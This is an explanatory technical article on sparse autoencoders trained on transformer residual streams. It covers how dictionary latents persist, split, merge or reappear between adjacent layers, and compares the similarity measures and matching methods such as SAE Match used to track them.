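# How sparse dictionary features persist, split, merge and reappear between adjacent transformer layers

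## Sparse autoencoders and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer revises these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The individual numbers in the intermediate vectors are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) shows a "President" direction at layer 2 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small that raises the model's predictions of presidents' first names.

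Researchers usually train a separate SAE on each layer, so a twelve-layer model has twelve dictionaries. Some features in one dictionary look just like features in the next. Others seem to split into narrower features, merge, disappear, or reappear in later layers. These patterns might reflect how the model builds and discards information, or they might be artifacts of how the dictionaries were trained. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some understanding of the residual stream and of how an SAE represents it.

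### A running sum

At every token position a transformer keeps one vector of fixed length $d$ (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and this vector is the residual stream. Each layer is a block with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP part, a small feedforward network, works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of block $l$ at position $i$ as two additions:

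$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the stream as it enters the block, $m_i^l$ the stream after attention, and $x_i^l$ the stream as it leaves. (Both parts work on a rescaled copy of their input, a detail that the equations leave out.) Neither line replaces the old vector. Unrolled over all $L$ blocks, the final vector is the original token embedding plus everything that any block has added:

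$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\right)$$

Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, we expect information to survive across layers. If block 3 adds a vector $v$ that marks the token as part of a French word, $v$ remains a term in the sum at every later layer unless a later block adds something close to $-v$. A single block also usually changes the stream little. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) notes that a block's output is typically a small fraction of the stream it joins. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) measured the change over 10 million tokens by subtracting the average vector at each layer and taking the cosine similarity of the stream before and after each block. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they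 are perpendicular. On average, it was higher in larger models.

Even though $v$ remains a term in the sum, it may no longer be possible to pick it out. The average length of the stream grows from layer to layer, as Lawson and colleagues confirmed, so a term of constant size makes up a shrinking share of the whole. Later blocks may also write along directions that overlap with $v$. The model may also express the same content along different directions at different depths, and researchers who decode predictions from intermediate layers have had to fit a separate linear map for each layer.

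### Superposition

Autoencoders are needed because the coordinates of the residual stream, like many individual neurons, each respond to several unrelated properties of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) starts from a proposed explanation called superposition, in which the model represents more properties than the stream has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the model gives each property one of these nearly perpendicular directions, the properties interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are present on any one token. The stream at a token is then a sum $\sum_j a_j g_j$, where the $g_j$ are the model's own directions and almost all the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. Superposition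 remains a hypothesis, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), which builds on it, acknowledges published modifications and counterexamples.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover such a sum from the vector $x$ alone. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the $d$ numbers of $x$ into $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $d$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Each of the $M$ learned units is called a latent. Latent $j$ has an activation, $f_j(x)$, which measures how strongly it is present on a given token, and a decoder direction, $d_j$, which is the column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$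 that its activation multiplies. The number of latents, $M$, is the width of the dictionary.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many latents, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. Cunningham and colleagues, and Bloom after them, took $S$ to be the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) and $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Two later designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty term. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_j$ and passes a value $z_j$ unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and otherwise returns zero:

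$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_j) = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With JumpReLU, Lieberum and colleagues let $S$ be simply the number of active latents.

In a toy example, the residual stream has three dimensions and holds the vector $x = (3.8,\ 2.4,\ 0.5)$. The dictionary has four latents, with all biases set to 0 and all thresholds set to 1.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Value before threshold | Activation | Decoder direction |
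|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.88 | 0 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is $2\,(1, 0, 0) + 3\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$. The reconstruction omits the vector $(0, 0, 0.5)$, whose squared length is 0.25, or about 1.2% of the squared length of $x$. Plain ReLU would have kept latent 3 and made the reconstruction exact. But with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5 $ per active latent, the loss is 1.5 for three latents and no error, and 1.25 for two latents and a small error, so training favours leaving the weak component out.

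If the next block adds 0.6 along the third axis and we apply the same dictionary again, latent 3 reaches 1.1, crosses its threshold and becomes active. The feature looks new, although nearly half of what the latent measures was already in the stream. A TopK dictionary with $K = 2$ would still leave latent 3 at zero, because latents 1 and 2 are stronger. He and colleagues give this competition between latents as a reason for converting their TopK dictionaries to JumpReLU after training.

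### Sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It trades off against reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. Researchers usually report this error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average vector. They also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries did consistently worse on this second test than dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs. They suggest that even a small error in the stream does damage because everything later in the model depends on the stream.

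L0 and explained variance can both change with depth for reasons that have little to do with the model's computation. In Bloom's twelve dictionaries, all of the same width, L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, and explained variance falls from 99% to 92%. Some of the rise in L0 may well reflect richer content in later layers, but the pressure towards sparsity also weakens with depth. This is because Bloom used the same $\lambda$ at every layer, while the vectors get longer with depth. The squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, whereas the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it. The layers also differ in how many latents are dead, or practically never active: between 17% and 20% at layers 0 to 2, and none from layer 6 on. Differences between two layers' dictionaries can therefore partly reflect how their training turned out.

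### Latents and features

The literature often uses "feature" both for a property that the model itself represents and for a unit that an SAE has learned. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned unit a latent and reserve "feature" for what the model represents. The distinction matters because the loss function rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction and has no term for agreement with the model's own $g_j$. If two features often occur together, one latent for the pair incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two, and Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that wide dictionaries use some of their capacity on such combinations. Several latents may also divide up a single feature. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; two others in the same dictionary cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". The dictionary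 alone cannot show whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three.

### Why the numbering carries no information

Swapping two latents in a trained SAE, along with each one's encoder weights, bias, threshold and decoder direction, changes neither the reconstructions nor the loss. A latent's number is only its position in a list, which depends on the random weights at the start of training. Latent 500 at layer 7 therefore has no built-in relation to latent 500 at layer 8. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired latents by number in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and found large differences across all the SAE weights.

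Features in different layers are related, however. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, tried to initialize a multi-layer dictionary from a pool of single-layer latents, but many latents from different layers represented much the same concept, so they had to add a step to remove near-duplicates. They also list matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem, as the first *Gemma Scope* paper did.

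### The public dictionaries

Training a dictionary for every layer is expensive, so most studies of adjacent layers rely on a handful of public suites.

| Suite | Model | Residual-stream widths available at every layer | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb (Bloom) | GPT-2 small | 25K | ReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16K, 131K | JumpReLU |
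| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K, 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | 16K, 256K | JumpReLU |

The res-jb suite covers only the residual stream. The other three suites also cover attention and MLP outputs, and they include transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict a layer's MLP output from the MLP's input. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, covering four kinds of site in each of 32 layers at two widths. Gemma Scope has more than 400, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0. Its widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, exist at only three layers of each model, and it covers only three layers of Gemma 2 27B at any width. In Gemma Scope 2, the million-latent dictionaries exist at four depths spread through each model, so they cannot be used to compare adjacent layers.

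The same layer number can refer to different points in the residual stream in different SAE suites. According to Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, the configuration page for one of Bloom's dictionaries, the SAE takes as input the residual stream entering block 6. The Gemma and Llama suites use the stream leaving a block, so layer 6 in res-jb corresponds to layer 5 in their numbering.

### What a match can suggest

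Two latents from different dictionaries match if they are similar by some stated measure. Suppose a latent in the layer 7 dictionary is active on the names of months. If layer 8 has a latent with nearly the same direction that is active on the same tokens, the feature seems to continue. If layer 8 instead has several narrower latents, such as one for months in dates and another for months in report titles, the old latent has split. ("Splitting" also describes what happens when one trains a wider dictionary on a single layer, which is a different comparison.) Merging is the reverse, as when separate latents for months and weekdays at layer 7 correspond to a single calendar latent at layer 8.

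In the remaining outcomes, a latent has no match in an adjacent layer. If a latent at layer 8 resembles none at layer 7, its feature seems to have appeared at layer 8. Block 8 may have computed it, or it may already have been in the stream but too weak for the layer 7 SAE to learn a latent for it. If the month latent has no counterpart at layer 8, it has disappeared from the dictionary, either because a block wrote against its direction or because the layer 8 SAE used its latents for other features. If a month latent is found again at layer 10, the feature has returned. The model may have computed it again, or the feature may have stayed in the stream while the dictionaries in between had no latent for it.

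## What makes two latents in different layers the same feature

Whether two latents match depends on how you compare them. Researchers have compared their decoder directions, the tokens on which they are active, the effects of removing them, and written explanations of what they respond to. These measures often agree, but two latents can be nearly identical by one and unrelated by another.

In the formulas below, latent $j$ belongs to the dictionary at layer $l$ and latent $k$ to the dictionary at layer $l+1$. Their activations on a given token are $f_j$ and $f_k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over tokens.

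### Directions

Decoder cosine similarity is

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance but far below the 1 of identical directions. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match each latent to the one with the highest cosine in the other dictionary. This takes little compute because it needs only the SAE weights and no text.

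Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity, without running text through the model, cannot show whether two latents are ever active together, because activation depends on the encoder, not the decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes TopK dictionaries in which a latent has the right decoder direction but almost never activates, because other latents usually fill the $K$ places. Choosing the latent with the highest cosine also always returns a counterpart, even if the match is poor. Requiring the encoder and decoder weights to select the same counterpart doesn't remove this problem, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they can agree when the cosines are only moderate.

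### Activations

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents by their activations instead. They took Bloom's res-jb dictionaries for GPT-2 small, which have 24,576 latents at each of twelve layers, and ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through the model. They computed four measures for each of the more than 6 billion pairs of latents in adjacent layers.

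The sample has to be large because most pairs of latents are rarely active together. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were active together on ten tokens or fewer in a sample of 2 million tokens, compared with 86% in a sample of 10 million. Increasing the sample from 10 million to 100 million tokens changed the Pearson correlations by 0.00019 on average. But most of the correlations are close to zero, so this small average change is weak evidence that the correlations for rare latents are stable.

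Pearson correlation is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k] - \mathbb{E}[f_j]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k]}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of the two activations. It is 1 when one activation is a rescaled copy of the other, up to a constant. Strong activations weigh most, so two latents can correlate highly while disagreeing on many tokens where they are weakly active. Correlation also takes no account of direction: if two properties always occur together in the text, their latents correlate perfectly even if the model represents the properties separately.

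Balcells and colleagues counted a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more as a match. To set this threshold, an experimenter looked at random pairs with correlations near 0.5, judged from written explanations whether the two latents meant the same thing, and raised or lowered the threshold until the range was narrow. The threshold therefore depends on one person's judgement and on explanations that the same study shows are sometimes wrong.

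The other three measures only use whether a latent is active. Maximum activations vary widely between latents, so Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. If $A_j$ and $A_k$ are the sets of tokens on which the two latents are active, the measures are

$$\mathrm{Jaccard} = \frac{|A_j \cap A_k|}{|A_j \cup A_k|}, \qquad \mathrm{necessity} = \frac{|A_j \cap A_k|}{|A_k|}, \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = \frac{|A_j \cap A_k|}{|A_j|}$$

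Necessity is how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is. Sufficiency is how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is. Together they determine the Jaccard similarity, since $1/\mathrm{Jaccard} = 1/\mathrm{necessity} + 1/\mathrm{sufficiency} - 1$.

Jaccard similarity alone can't distinguish a feature that has narrowed from one that has broadened. Suppose a layer 7 latent is active on 1,000 month names. If a layer 8 latent for months in dates is active on 400 of them and nowhere else, necessity is 1, sufficiency is 0.4 and Jaccard similarity is 0.4. If the layer 8 latent instead covers all calendar words and is active on 2,500 tokens, including all 1,000 month names, necessity is 0.4 and sufficiency is 1, but Jaccard similarity is still 0.4.

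Balcells and colleagues used necessity and sufficiency to look for something like logic gates. They found a layer 2 latent for Estonia that has a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer 1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. They read this as an approximate AND. High necessity shows that both earlier latents are active whenever the Estonia latent is, but an AND also requires the Estonia latent to be active whenever both of them are. Their OR relationships rest on high sufficiency, which shows that the later latent is active whenever either earlier one is, but not that it is active only then.

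All three set-based measures treat an activation at 21% of the maximum the same as one at 100%, and a single extreme activation raises the threshold for every other token. Necessity and sufficiency are also misleading for very common latents. An earlier latent that is active on 90% of tokens has a necessity of about 0.9 for almost any later latent, related or not.

### Effects and explanations

One can also compare what happens when the latents are missing. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, from the point where the SAE reads the stream to the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Subtracting latent $j$'s contribution from the stream vector $x$ changes the logits by

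$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x)$$

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define causal similarity as the cosine between two such effects, taken over all tokens:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

Two latents can score highly on this measure but represent different things, such as separate clues that favour the same next word. If $F$ covers only the prediction at the current position, the measure also misses the latent's effect on later positions.

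Latents $j$ and $k$ can have similar effects on the output even if $j$ does not help to produce $k$, so that causal link requires a different test. Decoder cosine is a poor guide to causal links too. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, found that a cosine threshold of 0.7 would miss most of the strong causal links in one pair of layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model.

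Written explanations have no standard similarity formula. A person or a language model can judge whether two explanations mean the same thing, or one can convert both to text embeddings and take their cosine similarity. The Neuronpedia explanations that Balcells and colleagues used came from GPT-3.5, which summarised the tokens that activate each latent most strongly. One layer 0 latent had the explanation "words related to padding or cushioning", although it is active on the words "pad" and "pads". Its layer 1 counterpart had an explanation about objects with flat surfaces. The two latents have a Pearson correlation of 0.99, so the mismatch lies in the explanations. Explanations could also make different latents look the same, since a vague one such as "proper names" fits many of them.

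### Direction and activation can disagree completely

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity places no limit on activation similarity, or the reverse. They measure activation similarity with a version of Pearson correlation that doesn't subtract the means:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

The two versions are close for sparse latents. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand, always at the same strength, its squared mean is a thousandth of its mean square.

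The proof gives two examples, each with two latents that together reconstruct the vector exactly. In the first, the vector is $zg$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and the strength $z$ varies from token to token. Latent $j$ has activation $z$ when $z \le 2$, latent $k$ has activation $z$ when $z > 2$, and each is otherwise inactive. Both have decoder direction $g$, so their decoder similarity is 1. Their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active on the same token.

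At the opposite extreme, suppose the vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent has direction $g_1$ and the other has direction $g_2$, but both have activation $z$, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

An ordinary ReLU encoder could not produce the first example, because latent $j$ would have to stop firing as its own input grew stronger. It could produce a modified version in which the stream also contains $cu$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $g$ and $c$ is $+1$ in dates and $-1$ elsewhere. A latent with encoder weights $g + 10u$ and a bias of $-10$ then has activation $z$ in dates and 0 elsewhere, as long as $z$ stays below 20. With encoder weights $g - 10u$ and the same bias, the pattern reverses. Both latents can still have the decoder direction $g$.

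Trained dictionaries seem to be far from these extremes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents at one location in GPT-2. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between decoder similarity and activation similarity was 0.87. So at a single location, a high decoder cosine is good but not conclusive evidence of similar activations.

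Activation similarity does limit causal similarity, at least approximately. If removing a latent changes the stream only slightly, its effect on the logits is about $-f_j J d_j$, where the matrix $J$ gives the change in the logits per unit change in the stream. When $J$ is the same on every token, the activations and the directions separate:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}^{\mathrm{lin}}(j,k) = \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |s_{\mathrm{caus}}^{\mathrm{lin}}(j,k)| \le \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)$$

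Under this approximation, latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of zero, no matter how similar their directions are. Latents with high activation similarity can still have different effects, because the cosine between their directions can take any value after multiplication by $J$. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two nearly parallel decoder directions, $u + \epsilon v$ and $u - \epsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $J$ sends $u$ to zero. When $\epsilon = 0.1$, the decoder cosine is 0.98, but the two latents have exactly opposite effects on the logits.

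In a real transformer, $J$ changes from token to token. A similar bound still holds, but it weights each token by how strongly the logits respond to the two directions at that token. The exact causal similarity can exceed the bound when removing a latent changes the residual stream a lot.

### Whether adjacent layers share a basis

Suvorikova and colleagues compare dictionaries at the same location in a model, so their decoder directions lie in the same space. Their results apply between layers only if both layers share a basis, meaning that a given direction represents the same property in both. The residual streams at layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small both have 768 coordinates, so one can always compute the cosine between decoder directions, but it means little without a shared basis. If the model moves a feature to a perpendicular direction between the layers, the feature persists, but decoder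 similarity is 0 and activation similarity is 1, as in their second example.

Decoder cosine depends on this assumption much more than the other measures do. Activation similarity compares two lists of numbers, one for each latent, and causal similarity compares changes in the same logits. The bound still holds if each layer has its own constant matrix, provided $\cos(J_l d_j,\, J_{l+1} d_k)$ replaces the cosine above.

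The assumption fails badly between separately trained models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual-stream bases of independently trained copies of Pythia-70m differ by what looks like a random rotation, and that an SAE trained on one copy fails on another until the rotation is undone. The bases of adjacent layers in one model are much closer, because each block adds to the stream it receives.

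They are still not identical. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the change from layer to layer representational drift. They studied it while trying to improve the logit lens, which reads predictions from an intermediate layer by applying the model's final normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$ directly. Their tuned lens first applies a learned matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$:

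$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_l\,x + b_l)\,W_U$$

Belrose and colleagues keep the model fixed and train $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring these predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only modestly worse predictions, which suggests that neighbouring layers use similar bases. The residual stream's covariance matrices also grew less alike the further apart the layers were. This change was smooth once they removed two outlier dimensions that layer 4 introduces.

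Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured how the basis rotates between layers in twelve-layer models of the GPT-2 small class. The rows of $X$ are the residual stream vectors for many tokens at one layer, and the rows of $Y$ are the vectors for the same tokens at the next, both with their averages subtracted. The best rotation $R$ minimises $\|XR - Y\|$. Oskin fitted $R$ to the token vectors alone, and the same rotation mapped the concept directions from layer to layer with a coefficient of determination of 0.93. Because the fit did not use the concept directions, this match cannot be a result of fitting $R$ to them.

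If every direction turns by 30 degrees between layers, a feature that persists perfectly has a decoder cosine of only 0.87, and any fixed threshold above that will miss it. Computing $\cos(R^\top d_j,\, d_k)$ can correct for the turn, as can using tuned-lens maps to compare $A_l d_j$ with $A_{l+1} d_k$. The size of the correction will vary with depth. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that the map between layers is mostly a rotation, but that the first layer also distorts lengths and angles three to five times as much as any later one. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits linear maps between layers and finds that they carry features best over short distances and less well in deeper layers.

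These corrections can go too far and make newly computed information look like a persistent feature. If a block reads one property and writes a related one, a fitted linear map will partly send the first direction to the second. The tuned lens's training also rewards only what helps predict the next token, so the lens may poorly capture features that matter mainly for other positions.

Drift also doesn't seem to explain all the differences between layers. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers together, so each latent has one direction throughout the model. They expected a latent that became active on a token to stay active at later layers. But on a single token, latents were often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. When Lawson and colleagues applied tuned-lens maps before the encoder, activity on single tokens spread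 over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed much the same.

### The same direction on different tokens

In Lawson and colleagues' dictionary, a latent has the same direction in every layer, but the tokens on which it is active change between layers. Their TopK rule may explain part of this change, since a latent can become inactive when others grow stronger. The model can also cause it by moving information from one token to another.

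Suppose a layer 7 latent is active on 1,000 month names. In block 8, attention copies the month onto the number that follows it, as in "March 12". A layer 8 latent has almost the same direction but is active on 200 of those month names and 800 day numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each latent has a constant strength whenever it is active, the bases are the same, and the logits respond linearly.

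| Criterion | Result | Same feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.98 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | About 0.2 | No |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.11 | No |
| Necessity | 0.2 | No |
| Sufficiency | 0.2 | No |
| Linearized causal similarity | At most 0.2 | No |
| Written explanations | "Month names" and "day numbers after months", or "dates" for both | Depends on the wording |

One can reasonably say that the model still uses this direction for the month, but the feature has not persisted, because persistence requires nearly the same active tokens as well as nearly the same direction. To find out what happened to the other 800 month names, one can project their layer 8 stream vectors onto the old direction. If the projections are as large as before, the month is probably still there and the layer 8 dictionary represents it differently. If they have shrunk towards zero, block 8 has probably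 removed the month from those tokens.

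## Methods for matching latents between layers

A similarity measure scores every pair of latents, and a separate rule turns those scores into matches. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as the correlation of 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues used. Every pair above the threshold counts as a match, so a latent can have several matches or none. Other methods compare the candidates with each other. They pair the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, link each latent to its nearest neighbour, or use optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. The choice of rule matters because some rules cannot produce certain outcomes, whatever happens in the model.

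### One-to-one assignment

SAE Match, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, starts from the fact that the numbering of latents is arbitrary. If the dictionary at layer $l+1$ were the layer $l$ dictionary in a different order, one could recover that order by rearranging one set of weights until it agreed with the other. Real dictionaries never agree exactly, so SAE Match looks for the rearrangement that comes closest. If $\pi(j)$ is the later latent paired with latent $j$, the method solves

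$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_j \|d_j - d_{\pi(j)}\|^2$$

over all permutations $\pi$, which are the pairings that use every latent in both dictionaries exactly once. The two dictionaries must therefore have the same width. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_j \|d_j\|^2 + \sum_k \|d_k\|^2 - 2\sum_j d_j \cdot d_{\pi(j)}$$

The first two sums are the same for every permutation, so the best permutation is the one with the largest total dot product. If all decoder directions have the same length, it is also the one with the largest total cosine.

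SAE Match pairs latents by solving a linear assignment problem. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each have 268 million possible pairs and far too many permutations to try one by one, but standard algorithms can find the best permutation exactly. The only input is the table of dot products, so the method requires no text.

Because the solver maximises total similarity, it doesn't always match a latent with its most similar counterpart. Suppose latent 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with later latents A and B, and latent 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. Matching 1 with A and 2 with B gives a total of 1.0, while matching 1 with B and 2 with A gives 1.65, so the solver returns the second matching.

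In their main experiments, Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights in the distance. When they judged matches between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B by how often the paired latents were active together, the decoder weights alone worked about as well as both sets of weights, and the encoder weights alone worked poorly. One plausible reason is that a latent's encoder weights also depend on the other latents in its dictionary. In the toy dictionary above, latent 1 has a negative encoder weight on the second axis only because latent 2 also has a component along the first. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same decoder direction but different encoder weights for it.

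### Folding the thresholds into the weights

The residual stream grows with depth, but the decoder directions in Gemma Scope have similar lengths at every layer. The growth shows up in the activations instead, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the average JumpReLU threshold grows along with the stream. Parameter folding moves this information into the weights. If $e_j$ stands for the encoder weights of latent $j$ and $b_j$ for its encoder bias, folding replaces

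$$e_j \to \frac{e_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad b_j \to \frac{b_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad d_j \to \theta_j d_j, \qquad \theta_j \to 1$$

Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a latent with a threshold of 2 and a value of 6 contributes $6d_j$ to the reconstruction. After folding, its value is 3, which is above the new threshold of 1, and its decoder vector is $2d_j$, so it still contributes $6d_j$. The folded decoder vector is the smallest contribution the latent can make when it is active.

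For unit directions, the dot product of two folded decoder vectors is $\theta_j \theta_k \cos(d_j, d_k)$, so the assignment depends on scale as well as angle. Suppose two earlier latents have thresholds of 2 and 10, two later ones have thresholds of 3 and 12, and all the cosines are equal. Both pairings are equally good without folding, but with folding, matching small with small and large with large gives a total proportional to $2 \cdot 3 + 10 \cdot 12 = 126$, compared with 54 for the other pairing. Thresholds thus serve as a proxy for typical activation strength, which one would otherwise have to measure on text. The drawback is that latents with large thresholds carry more weight in the total.

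The evidence that folding improves the matches is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues report a lower squared error with folding, but they measured it on the folded weights, and folded matching minimises that same error. Their language-model ratings and the rate at which paired latents were active together also improved, which is better evidence. However, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* tested several variants between layers 14 and 15 and found that folding had almost no effect on finding permutations, except when the comparison included the encoder biases. Folding did help when carrying activations from one dictionary to the next. In that case, it multiplies each activation by $\theta_k/\theta_j$, so a latent at three times its threshold in one layer starts its counterpart at three times the new threshold.

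### How Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches

The squared error between two matched latents is one indication of the match's quality. When SAE Match paired latents between layers 19 and 20, those in pairs with a small error had similar meanings, while those in pairs with a large error had no evident relation. The range of errors varies between pairs of layers because the weights have different scales, so a cut-off chosen at one depth won't suit another.

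To check whether paired latents had the same meaning, Balagansky and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to compare their Neuronpedia explanations and rate each pair 1 (different), 2 (maybe the same) or 3 (same). Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings, from 100 chains of matched latents across 16 layers. The larger GPT-4o gave similar results. The standard for "same" was fairly loose. The prompt included an example pair rated 3 in which one explanation was about words for data labelling and classification, and the other was about labels or identifiers in a structured format. A broad latent and one of its narrower children could easily be rated 3 as well, so a high rating doesn't show whether a latent persisted or split.

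In Gemma 2 2B, the share of pairs rated "same" was close to zero in the early layers and began to rise only after about layer 10. The probability that paired latents were active together followed a similar pattern but stayed above zero, so some early matches had predictive value even though their explanations didn't agree. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe. They attribute the poor early results mainly to large differences in L0 between the early dictionaries, but L0 is already steady, at 68 to 73, from layer 5 to layer 9. The near-zero share of "same" ratings is therefore poor evidence that the model replaces all its features in these layers.

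### Composing permutations

One can match distant layers by following a chain of matches between adjacent ones. In matrix form, if $P^{(A \to B)}$ pairs the latents of layers $A$ and $B$, and $P^{(B \to C)}$ those of layers $B$ and $C$, then

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\, P^{(A \to B)}$$

Balagansky and colleagues compared such chains with direct matching, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. The chains received adequate ratings over short distances, especially in later layers, but diverged from the direct matches over longer ones. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. If each link is correct 90% of the time and a chain never recovers from a wrong link, about 53% of chains are still correct after six links.

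The product of two permutations is another permutation, so every latent in the first layer gets an unbroken path to the last, whether or not its feature survived. Determining whether it survived requires checking the quality of each match along the path.

### Nearest neighbours

The highest-cosine rule in *Analyze Feature Flow* does not require one-to-one matches, so several latents can share a match. The two dictionaries can also have different widths, as long as their decoder directions lie in the same space.

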